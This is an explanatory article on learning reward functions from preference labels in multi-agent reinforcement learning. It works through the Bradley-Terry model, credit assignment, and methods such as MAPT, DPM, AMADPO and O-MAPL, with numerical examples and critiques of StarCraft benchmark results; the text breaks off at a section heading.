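# Learning reward functions from preference labels in multi-agent reinforcement learning

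## From pairwise labels to rewards for several agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment, such as the robots in a warehouse or the units on one side of a strategy game. In both cases, a person normally writes the reward function, the rule that produces the number. Preference-based learning instead learns the reward function from judgements. A labeller compares two recordings of behaviour and marks the better one, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that gives the marked recordings higher scores. The agents then train on this learned function.

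Each such mark is a preference label. The recordings are either trajectories, which are sequences of states and all agents' actions, or segments, which are shorter pieces of trajectories.

The usual argument for learning a reward is that some tasks are easier to recognise than to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well without doing what the person wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

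Reward functions are harder to write for teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward given only for completing the task gives agents little guidance, while a more detailed reward requires expertise about every role. If some robots explore the terrain and others stand guard, someone has to decide how to weigh exploring against guarding. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem for teams of large language models that write or code together, where the available metrics are incomplete and hard to combine into one number.

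This case is weaker than it looks, though, because comparing behaviors may still be hard, even if it is easier than scoring them. A person who cannot write down a reward for ten interacting agents may also struggle to say which of two recordings of those agents is better.

### The cooperative problem and the division of credit

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step the environment is in some state s. Agent i does not see s; it receives a local observation oᵢ and picks an action aᵢ. Together the choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the whole team receives one shared reward r(s, a). The agents' goal is to maximise the expected value of

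r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the subscripts here count time steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion of them, which is one reason why methods for a single agent do not simply carry over.

Because the reward is shared, it contains no direct information about how much each agent contributed. Suppose three units win a battle. One draws the enemy's fire, another does the damage and the third stands in a corner, yet all three receive the same reward. An algorithm that reinforces everything the winning team did will also reinforce standing in the corner. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent, and each moment, contributed to the result.

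Most methods attack this with centralised training and decentralised execution. During training the algorithm has access to information about all the agents, often including the full state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. Value decomposition is a common bridge between the two regimes. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after the team takes joint action a in state s. In its simplest form, decomposition writes this team value as a weighted sum of per-agent values:

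Q(s, a) = w₁q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + wₙqₙ(oₙ, aₙ) + b, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

If no weight is negative, each agent can independently pick the action with the highest qᵢ, and the resulting joint action also has the highest Q, so there is no need to search through ten billion combinations. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), an early method of this kind, use a plain sum. QMIX, its best-known successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one agent's value rises.

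A weighted sum of per-agent terms cannot represent every team task. Let two agents each choose left or right, and let the team earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The rewards for the two matching outcomes add up to 2, and those for the two mismatched outcomes add up to 0. A weighted sum would make these totals equal, because both contain the same per-agent terms. Value decomposition is convenient because it assumes that agents' contributions can be separated, but this assumption fits less well in tasks that need tight coordination.

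### From labels to a reward, and from the reward to policies

To learn from labels, an algorithm needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward over segment A. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

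The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If segment A has a total reward of 3 and segment B a total of 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

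The reward model is a function r̂, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A)],

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. If 73 out of 100 labels on this pair favour A, the loss is lowest when the totals differ by about 1, so disagreement among labels carries information about the size of the gap. If all 100 favour A, there is no best finite gap, since widening it always lowers the loss a little further. Implementations therefore need some brake. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, a method for learning team behaviour from recorded preferences, add a penalty term for exactly this purpose.

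The standard pipeline has two phases. The algorithm first fits the reward model to the labels. It then trains policies, the rules by which agents choose actions, with an ordinary MARL algorithm, using the learned reward in place of the environment's own. The approach comes from single-agent work. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, although they updated the reward model and the policy concurrently instead of in separate phases.

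A reward model reduces the amount of labeling people have to do. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could watch, but a model fitted to labels on a small fraction of it can score the rest. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. Another advantage for teams of agents is that phase two can use any MARL algorithm, including value decomposition.

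Bui and colleagues object that the pipeline needs labels covering a huge space of joint states and actions, and that a mismatch between its two phases can degrade the final policies. Phase two trains the policies to maximise predicted reward, so they may learn behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Bui and colleagues instead propose a one-phase method that learns values from the labels without a separate reward model.

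Some objections concern the Bradley-Terry assumption itself. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard model favours the first clip because the scrape lowers the reward and the approach has not yet done so, but most viewers would presumably favour the second. They propose modelling choices by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of optimal decisions. On labels that they collected from people in a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted choices better than the standard model did.

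There are also preferences that no reward function can reproduce. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) mentions a labeller who compares robots on position, speed and stability and picks whichever is better on two of the three. Such a labeller can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no three numbers satisfy R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A). Majority votes among several labellers can produce the same kind of cycle even if each labeller is consistent, which seems a realistic possibility wherever a team answers to more than one person.

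### What a team label leaves open

If two agents produced the earlier segments with totals of 3 and 2, one reward model could split the 3 into 3 for the first agent and 0 for the second, while another could split it into 1.5 for each. Both models give the same totals, and therefore the same preference probability of 0.73 and the same loss of 0.31, so the label provides no basis for choosing between them.

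Training alone does not break the tie. When the algorithm adjusts the rewards to fit a label for A, the slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is −(1 − 0.73), or about −0.27. Since R(A) is a sum over agents and steps, the same slope applies to every agent's share at every step. Training therefore pushes up the reward of the unit in the corner as strongly as that of the unit that won the fight.

More labels can help separate the agents' rewards if the model lets each agent's reward depend only on that agent's own observation and action. If a new segment repeats the first agent's behaviour but changes the second's, comparing it with the original segment gives information only about the second agent's reward. With enough such variation, the labels determine each agent's reward up to a constant that can be moved from one agent to the other. They cannot determine the split if the two agents' behaviour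 always changes together in the recordings. No number of labels can determine it if each agent's reward may depend on the full state and the joint action, because anything subtracted from one agent's reward can be added to the other's.

If phase two trains the team on the sum, both models give the same team reward and therefore the same best joint policy. The split causes harm when each agent trains on its own share, because the model with the 3 and 0 split gives the second agent no reward for behaviour that may have been half the reason for the success. A method that uses team labels must either leave the division of credit to value decomposition or find additional information.

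Preference labels can similarly leave open how reward is divided among time steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions remain possible for a single agent after unlimited comparisons. If the comparisons cover only complete trajectories, reward can move between steps in ways that leave the difference between any two trajectories' total rewards unchanged. These shifts also leave the best policy unchanged, though they can make learning faster or slower.

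Perfectly accurate labels are a worse problem. Many experiments generate labels by computer and always mark the segment with the higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such labels reveal only the order of the segments, while labels with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the size of the gaps. Knox and colleagues give an example in which the size of the gaps determines the better action. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9. In both cases the prize ranks above the safe outcome, which ranks above the loss, so error-free labels on single outcomes are identical and cannot show which action to take. A later section covers labels that are wrong, by accident or by design.

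The labels also don't determine the overall level of the reward. If both segments last ten steps and we add 5 to the reward at every step, the totals become 53 and 52, the difference is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. The constant always cancels when the segments have equal length.

This does no harm when every episode (one complete run of the task) has the same length, but it can reverse the task when lengths vary. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to hurry. If 2 points are added per step, the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays away, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. Equal-length comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, partly because when an episode ends reveals information about the task. This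 is a practical problem for teams too. For example, a simulated battle ends when one side is dead, so too large a reward per step would make it worthwhile to prolong the fight.

### One label for the team or one for each agent

A labeller can also give one label per agent instead of a single label y for the team. The dataset then holds a vector (y¹, …, yⁿ), where each entry records which segment was better for that agent. Suppose that in segment B, with its total of 2, each agent's share was 1. If the true split in A was 3 and 0, the first agent's label favours A and the second agent's label favours B. If it was 1.5 and 1.5, both labels favour A. The vector therefore distinguishes the two splits, while the team label favours A in both cases.

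Mu and colleagues build on this idea within a cooperating team. They assign each agent its own evaluator, which may be a person or an automatic rule, fit one reward model per agent, and train on the sum of the models' rewards. They argue that team labels lead to errors because judging attackers, defenders and supporters all at once in an online battle game overloads the labeller.

The approach needs more labels, and its guarantees depend on a strong assumption by Mu and colleagues that an agent's evaluator prefers a change in that agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the whole team's expected return. An evaluator who can judge this has already solved the credit assignment problem for that agent. This moves much of the difficulty from the algorithm to the labeller, which is worthwhile when experts know their roles well, but not when the agents' contributions are hard to separate.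 Vectors of labels are also useful when the agents have separate interests and so no common return.

### Old recordings or new ones

In offline learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset of recordings and labels and never acts in the environment. In online learning, the agents keep producing new behaviour and, in most versions, labellers keep comparing it. Offline learning is cheaper and safer, but it depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the behaviours whose value the algorithm must estimate.

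Christiano and colleagues got poor results when all the labels came from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies, because the early recordings had captured only part of what the reward should be. A team can behave in far more ways than a single agent, so the same number of recordings covers a smaller share of them. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to gather new comparisons throughout training. Bui and colleagues work offline, so all their results depend on how much of the team's possible behavior their data covers.

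### The test tasks

Three families of simulated tasks recur in the experiments. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only within a limited range, and fights with its teammates against units controlled by the game's built-in program. The usual measure is the share of battles won. Its successor, SMACv2, randomises the unit types and starting positions so that a team cannot succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMuJoCo) takes simulated robot bodies, such as a four-legged "ant", and divides the joints of each among several agents that must move it together. Actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, and the usual measure is total reward.

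All three come with their own reward function, which makes them convenient here. Researchers can hide that reward from the learning algorithm, use it to generate labels in place of a human, and then use it again to score the trained team. Because these labels are generated from a scalar reward, they automatically satisfy one of the most contested assumptions about human preferences, that a scalar reward underlies them.

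## Early two-phase methods for cooperating teams

The earliest preference-based methods for teams kept the two-phase pipeline. The simplest version uses one network to score each agent's observations and actions, adds up the scores, and uses each team label to correct all of them equally. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, kept the team label but used a more elaborate reward model that can give some agents and moments more weight than others. Kang, Lee and Yun (2024), in *DPM*, added a second kind of label that compares agents with their own teammates. The method in Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, labels each agent separately and does not train policies on a learned reward. They also ran several reward models on the same recordings, including the one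 by Zhu and colleagues, so their experiments help test whether the extra structure improves results.

### Weighting moments and agents

Zhu and colleagues' reward model is MAPT, the Multi-Agent Preference Transformer. It builds on a design for single agents by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*. They object to two assumptions in the usual Bradley-Terry setup: that the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, and that labellers give every step equal weight. People who watch a clip remember what happened earlier in it, and one striking moment can decide their judgement. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the total reward of a segment with a weighted sum,

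R(A) = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H,

where H is the number of steps. The reward r̂ₜ may depend on everything up to step t, and the weight wₜ may depend on the whole segment.

A transformer computes both. This is a type of neural network that processes a sequence by calculating how relevant its elements are to one another. The first part of the network summarises each step together with the steps before it. A second part turns each summary into a reward r̂ₜ and two vectors, a query qₜ and a key kₜ. The better the query of step i matches the key of step t, the larger the share that step i assigns to step t. The weight wₜ is the average of these shares over all i:

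wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ).

The weights add up to 1, so the score of a segment is a weighted average of its rewards.

Kim and colleagues tested this on labels from real people. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, policies trained on their learned reward scored 49 on average. Policies scored 20 when the reward came from a plain network fitted to the same labels, 24 when it came from a recurrent network (which carries a memory from step to step), and 59 with the true reward. For robot arms that lift and move objects, the gap between their design and the plain network almost disappeared (75 versus 73). So the benefit of modelling time depends heavily on the task, even with a single agent.

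The weights help explain the labels, but Kim and colleagues train the policy on r̂ₜ alone. A step with a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 5 adds 0.05 to its segment's score, yet the agent receives the full 5. The labels therefore constrain the reward least at the steps with the smallest weights, but the agent still trains on the unweighted rewards from those steps.

MAPT extends the idea from moments to agents. In Kou and colleagues' formulation, the calculation has four steps:

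1. The network gives each agent a score at each time step, based on that agent's observation and action.
2. A transformer combines the agents' scores within each time step. The simpler reward models take a plain average here.
3. The network weights the combined scores over time and adds them up.
4. The resulting totals for the two segments go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the whole network to fit the team labels.

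This changes how far a single team label moves each agent's score. In the earlier pair of segments, with totals of 3 and 2, the slope of the loss with respect to the winning total was about −0.27. If the model gives three units equal weights of one third, each unit's score is corrected by 0.09. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the corrections are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03. The weights over time shrink these corrections further. Unequal weights could give a unit that stood in the corner during a victory much less credit than the unit that won the fight.

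But the network has to learn these weights from the same team labels, so it may not assign the 0.1 to the unit in the corner. A weighted model is more flexible than an unweighted one, so it can also fit the labels in more ways. Its advantage depends on patterns that recur across many pairs. For example, if the team label follows one unit's behaviour whatever the others do, training can lead the network to give that unit more weight.

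Zhu and colleagues report that MAPT brings substantial gains in cooperative tasks and learns a reward that closely resembles the expert-written one. But Kou and colleagues plotted MAPT's predictions against the true reward on MMM2, one of the hardest battles in SMAC, and judged that MAPT had failed to reconstruct it. The plot alone is weak evidence against the learned reward, which can differ from the true one at individual steps and still lead to the same best policy.

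The policies that Kou and colleagues trained on the two rewards are a better test. On their weaker MMM2 dataset, the average return was 6.1 with MAPT's reward and 6.4 with the true reward. On a stronger dataset from the same battle, the figures were 5.8 and 9.1, so the algorithm benefited from the stronger recordings only when it used the true reward. This doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues, since Kou and colleagues used only 500 labelled pairs and deliberately mixed good and bad agents in the same team.

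### Comparing teammates with each other

Kang and colleagues addressed the ambiguity of team labels with DPM (Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning), which uses comparisons between individual agents' contributions as well as between trajectories.

The Bradley-Terry model covers both. For two agents i and j at the same time step, it gives

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(oᵢ, aᵢ) − r̂(oⱼ, aⱼ)))).

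A reward model can fit the two kinds of label by minimising the sum of two cross-entropy losses. One compares the total rewards of two segments, and the other compares the rewards of two teammates within a segment.

To see what the second loss adds, suppose the segment with a total of 3 lasts a single step, and a labeller judges the first of two agents to have contributed more. A model that splits the reward into 3 and 0 gives this label a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. An even split gives it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The loss on the team label is 0.31 in both cases, so only the comparison between teammates favours the first split. This comparison also limits how much constant reward the model can shift from one agent to the other.

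Comparisons between teammates would not be enough by themselves. When the whole team plays badly, some agent still ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show that the step was bad. The trajectory labels are needed to connect the agents' rewards to the team's success.

It is also unclear what such a comparison means when agents have different roles. One unit may draw the enemy's fire so that another can shoot safely. Neither contribution is worth much without the other, and nothing in the game determines which one a labeller should rank higher. If the labeller consistently underrates the unit that draws fire, training with the agent loss will make the reward model underrate it too.

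Kang and colleagues use a large language model as the labeller because collecting comparisons from people is difficult. Kou and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4o and say it ranks the agents' actions at every time step, which requires a detailed written description of the environment. The quality of the agent labels therefore depends on what the model can infer about a battle from text. Later work has language models rank states from each agent's point of view.

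Kou and colleagues also object to the number of labels. For a pair of segments with T steps and n agents, they count 2T × n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between teammates. With 20 steps, that is 400 comparisons for five agents and 1,800 for ten. The count somewhat overstates the work, since one ranking of five agents contains all ten comparisons among them, but 40 rankings for a single pair of short segments would still be a lot to ask of a person.

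In phase two, the learned reward makes up for a sparse reward, such as one that arrives only when a battle ends. DPM's reward model can score every agent at every step. Kang and colleagues presented DPM at a workshop on human feedback in July 2024 and reported significant improvements over their baselines in SMAC with sparse rewards. Bui and colleagues later used SL-MARL, an offline counterpart of this pipeline, as a baseline for their own method.

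Such an improvement has at least three possible explanations. Comparisons between teammates may help with credit assignment, the language model may contribute useful knowledge about combat, or almost any sensible dense reward may work better than a sparse one. To tell these apart, researchers would need to have the same language model label only trajectories, then train on those labels with the same reward model and policy algorithm.

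### Labelling each agent and optimising policies directly

Kou and colleagues designed Agent-aware Multi-Agent Direct Preference Optimization (AMADPO) for cases in which the team label is misleading about individual agents because an agent did better in the losing segment than in the winning one.

They built datasets in which this happens often. They trained teams with two existing online algorithms, one of them QMIX, and saved the policies at regular intervals. They sorted these policies by return into poor, medium and good groups, then formed teams whose members came from different groups. The "low" datasets combine medium and poor policies, and the "medium" datasets combine good and poor ones.

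In one example, a team has two units of one type and three of another. Medium policies control three of the five units in segment A and the other two in segment B. The team label favours A, while the individual labels favour A for three units and B for two. If the algorithm used only the team label, it would treat two units' poor play in A as behaviour to imitate and their better play in B as behaviour to avoid.

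A scripted labeller provides both kinds of label, deriving the team label from the true reward. The individual label records which segment had the better policy controlling that unit, not what the unit contributed in that segment. A poor policy can sometimes do better than a medium one by chance. Human labellers would not know which policy was in control and would have to judge from behaviour, so these labels are probably much cleaner than any that people could give.

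The first stage of AMADPO fits a scoring model to 500 labelled pairs of segments. The loss is the team loss plus λ times the sum of the individual losses, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each pair needs one team label and one individual label per agent, for a total of six labels in a team of five.

The second stage trains the policies, and here AMADPO departs from the usual pipeline. It does not pass the scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Instead, the scoring model predicts team labels for 3,000 further pairs and calculates how much weight each agent should have. If ρᵢ is the score of agent i over a segment, its weight in a preferred segment is

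ωᵢ = exp(ρᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ/τ),

where a larger τ makes the weights more equal. With τ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The algorithm then uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from the training of language models that adjusts a policy to fit labels without a separate reward. For a segment of T steps, let

G = Σᵢ ωᵢ (α/T) Σₜ log[πᵢ(aₜᵢ | oₜᵢ) / μᵢ(aₜᵢ | oₜᵢ)],

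where πᵢ is the policy in training, μᵢ is the policy behind the recordings and α is a scaling constant. G is high if the new policies make the recorded actions more likely than the old ones did. Since μᵢ is unknown, Kou and colleagues first estimate it by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to imitate the recordings. The loss for a preferred segment A and a rejected segment B is

loss = −log[exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + λₚ exp G(B))],

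where λₚ controls how strongly the rejected segment counts. Minimising this loss makes the actions in A more likely and the actions in B less likely.

In rejected segments, AMADPO reverses the weights, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The policies then move away mostly from what the worst agent did. Because all the weights are positive, the loss still makes the best agent's actions in the rejected segment less likely, only less strongly. The policies learn to imitate those actions only if they also appear in the preferred segment of another pair. Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both segments, which overstates what the formula does.

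Another problem is that the individual labels compare an agent in segment A with the same agent in segment B, while the weights compare it with its teammates. Suppose the scoring model averages over agents, and two agents have scores of 2 and 1. Adding 2 to every score of the second agent in all segments changes no predicted preference, because the constant cancels, but it switches the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.73. AMADPO uses one scoring function for all agents, which limits such shifts when the agents' observations look alike, but much less when the observations reveal what type of unit an agent controls. DPM addresses this problem by comparing teammates directly, although these comparisons take more resources to collect.

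### What the extra structure added in StarCraft

Kou and colleagues compared the methods on twelve SMAC battles, with a low and a medium dataset for each. They trained policies on the true reward and on four learned rewards using ICQ, an offline MARL algorithm that keeps policies close to the recorded behaviour. They also adapted CPL and DPPO, two single-agent methods that learn policies directly from labels. Each result comes from five training runs, with 32 episodes of testing. The table gives the average of their published returns over the twelve battles. SMAC normally scales its reward so that the highest possible return is about 20.

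| Method | Low datasets | Medium datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| ICQ with the true reward | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| ICQ with a plain reward network | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| ICQ with a recurrent reward network | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| ICQ with Preference Transformer | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| ICQ with MAPT | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| CPL | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| DPPO | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| AMADPO | 7.9 | 11.3 |

MAPT did far better than the plain network, but this is weak evidence for any particular architecture because the plain network's results are suspiciously bad. On several battles it led to a return below 0.4, while imitating the recordings earned between 3 and 5. ICQ is designed to stay near the recorded behaviour, so even an uninformative reward should produce something like imitation. Returns close to zero suggest that the learned reward was misleading or that something went wrong in training.

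Preference Transformer is a more informative comparison for MAPT because both models weight time steps, but in these experiments Preference Transformer averages over agents where MAPT uses a transformer. MAPT led to a higher return on 10 of the 24 datasets, a lower return on 12 and the same return on two, and its overall average was lower. Modelling the dependence between agents, MAPT's main addition, brought no general benefit here. Neither reward model clearly improved on behaviour cloning, which uses no preference labels.

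MAPT does better as AMADPO's scoring model. Kou and colleagues tried four architectures on the low datasets of two of the hardest battles. The plain and recurrent networks gave many poorly controlled agents above-average weight. Preference Transformer and MAPT separated medium from poor agents more reliably, and MAPT led to the best policies. The extra structure may therefore be more useful for telling which agents played well than for producing a reward that an offline algorithm can exploit.

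AMADPO had the highest return of all the preference-based methods on 17 of the 24 datasets. It also beat ICQ with the true reward on 19, sometimes by a very small margin. This is plausible because the true reward is a single number for the team, whereas AMADPO also had labels showing which units had the better policies. Those labels are very useful in datasets that mix good and bad policies.

The four reward models that ICQ used also had the individual labels. This makes the comparison with AMADPO fairer, but it also means that none of these runs shows what individual labels add to a team label, and Kou and colleagues do not report an ablation that removes them. CPL and DPPO lack both the scoring model and the agent weights, so AMADPO's lead over them could come from either.

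The reported ablations concern only smaller choices. Reversing the weights in rejected segments raised the return in all four tests, for example from 6.8 to 9.5 on the low dataset of a battle of eight marines against nine. But equal weights would have been a better control than unreversed weights, which are unusually harmful because they push the policies hardest away from the best agents.

The tests of τ come closest to that control, because a higher τ makes the weights more equal. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the return by 10% or less on three datasets, but raised it from 5.4 to 8.6 on the low dataset of the marine battle. If sharply unequal weights were the main reason for AMADPO's success, the return would probably have fallen more consistently.

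Some of the published results also appear to contain errors. The behaviour cloning results for two different battles are identical, including their spreads. One ablation compares two ways of measuring the distance between a policy and a segment. Its four results for the rejected measure match the other ablation's results for unreversed weights, except that the last two are swapped. At least one of these sets of results is probably a copying mistake, so the large differences in the main comparison are more trustworthy than the details of the ablations.

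## How O-MAPL learns team values directly from preferences

O-MAPL (Offline Multi-Agent Preference Learning), which Bui and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, fits the team's value function to the preference labels and computes the rewards from the values by subtraction. It needs no separate reward or scoring model, whereas AMADPO avoids reinforcement learning on a learned reward but still fits a scoring model before it adjusts the policies. The idea comes from *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), which used it to remove the reward network in single-agent robot control. Bui and colleagues extended it to cooperating teams by adding value decomposition and a way to extract one policy per agent.

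### The case against a separate reward model

Bui and colleagues object that training in two phases requires many labels, that the two phases are mismatched, and that errors from the first phase spread to the second.

The mismatch arises because the phases have different goals. A reward model can predict nearly all the labels on recorded segments correctly and still be wrong about the few actions the policies come to rely on. Hejna and Sadigh describe a more specific mismatch in Preference Transformer, whose rewards depend on earlier steps as well as the current one, while the algorithm that then trains the policy assumes they depend only on the current step.

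Errors in the reward model build up in the value function because values add up rewards over time. If the reward model overestimates the reward by 0.1 at every step of a long task, a discount factor of 0.99 leads to an error of 10 in the value function, which the policy then learns from. Hejna and Sadigh also object that a two-phase method may train four networks (a reward model, two value networks and a policy) and that someone has to decide when to stop training the reward model. Stopping too early or too late hurt the policy in their tests. Finding the right time usually requires setting aside some of the expensive labels.

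### Values that stay close to the recordings

O-MAPL works offline, so it cannot try out a joint action to see whether its estimated value is right. It therefore penalises policies for departing from the recordings. If μ(a | s) is the probability with which the recorded teams chose joint action a in state s, the aim is to find the joint policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ))].

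The logarithm is positive when the new policy chooses an action more often than the recorded teams did. For example, raising an action's probability from 10% to 50% makes the logarithm 1.61, so with β = 0.5 each use of that action subtracts 0.8 points from the reward. The penalty for choosing an action that never occurs in the recordings would be infinite. The average of this logarithm over the policy's actions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is why the objective is called KL-regularised.

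Two value functions describe the best that a team can do under this objective. The soft Q-function, Q(s, a), is the reward for taking joint action a in state s plus the discounted future rewards, minus the future penalties. The soft value V(s) is the value of the state before the team has chosen an action. It has a closed form, known as a log-sum-exp:

V(s) = β log Σₐ μ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Suppose only two joint actions occur in a state, equally often, and their Q-values are 1.5 and 0.8. With β = 0.5, V is 1.26. With β = 0.1, V rises to 1.43, close to the better action's value, because a smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the recordings. With a very large β, V falls towards the plain average, 1.15.

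The best policy also has a closed form:

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

In the example with β = 0.5, it raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.80 and lowers the other's to 0.20. Once Q and V are known, no further reinforcement learning is needed. The remaining problem is to find Q and V without being given a reward.

### From values back to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the algorithm looks for the Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation,

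Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Moving one term to the other side gives the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

This is the reward that a given Q-function implies. Because V is computed from Q, every Q-function implies exactly one reward function. Each reward function also corresponds to exactly one Q-function, since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution for a given reward. A search over Q-functions is therefore also a search over reward functions.

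O-MAPL puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that both actions from the example lead to a state with value 1. The implied rewards are 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If each segment consists of a single step, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.6 − (−0.1)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67.

For longer segments, O-MAPL adds up the implied rewards. If a label favours the first segment, training can raise its Q-values, lower those of the second, or both.

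A segment with a higher Q-value is not always more likely to be preferred. If the second action instead led to a state with value 0, its implied reward would be 0.8, and the probability that the first segment is preferred would fall to 0.45, even though its Q-value is still nearly twice as high. The subtraction removes the value of everything that happens after the segment ends. O-MAPL therefore keeps the standard assumption that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it, and Knox and colleagues' objection about the car speeding towards a wall applies to it as much as to a two-phase method.

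The practical algorithm also replaces the average over next states with the single next observation in the recording. Suppose the first action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. Its implied reward is −0.3 in recordings that reach the first state and 1.5 in recordings that reach the second. These average to the correct value of 0.6, but the Bradley-Terry loss is not linear, so the average loss over such recordings differs from the loss for the average reward. This could distort what the algorithm learns in highly random tasks.

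### Why the implied rewards need a limit

Labels on segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the reward. This matters for a two-phase method mainly when episodes differ in length, but it also causes a numerical problem for a method that learns Q directly. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − γ) to every value, which is 100 with O-MAPL's discount factor of 0.99. Hejna and Sadigh explain that the values can then keep growing without converging.

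To fix this, they penalize the square of the implied rewards. Without the penalty, a simulated hopping robot's score fell from 74 to 10, and the score of a robot arm moving a can fell from 58 to 14. The penalty also keeps tiny changes in state from causing wild changes in the implied reward, which could happen with the labels alone.

Bui and colleagues use a slightly different term. They maximise the log-likelihood of the labels plus a bonus

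φ(x) = x − x²/2

for each implied reward x. The bonus is highest at x = 1, where it is 0.5. It falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, and to −1.5 at x = 3. This prevents very large rewards, but it also pulls every step's reward towards 1 instead of 0.

That could matter in StarCraft, where battles differ in length. The two battles in Bui and colleagues' sample prompt for a language model labeller last 28 and 23 steps. A reward of 1 per step would give the longer battle a 5-point lead, which alone is enough for a preference probability of 0.99. Training on the labels would counteract this lead, and the implied rewards that Bui and colleagues report after training do not show such an upward shift. For the battle of five marines against six, they average 4.8 for preferred trajectories and −4.5 for rejected ones, which is nearly balanced around zero. Other parts of the training may offset the effect,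 or the code may differ from the printed formula.

### Dividing the team's value among the agents

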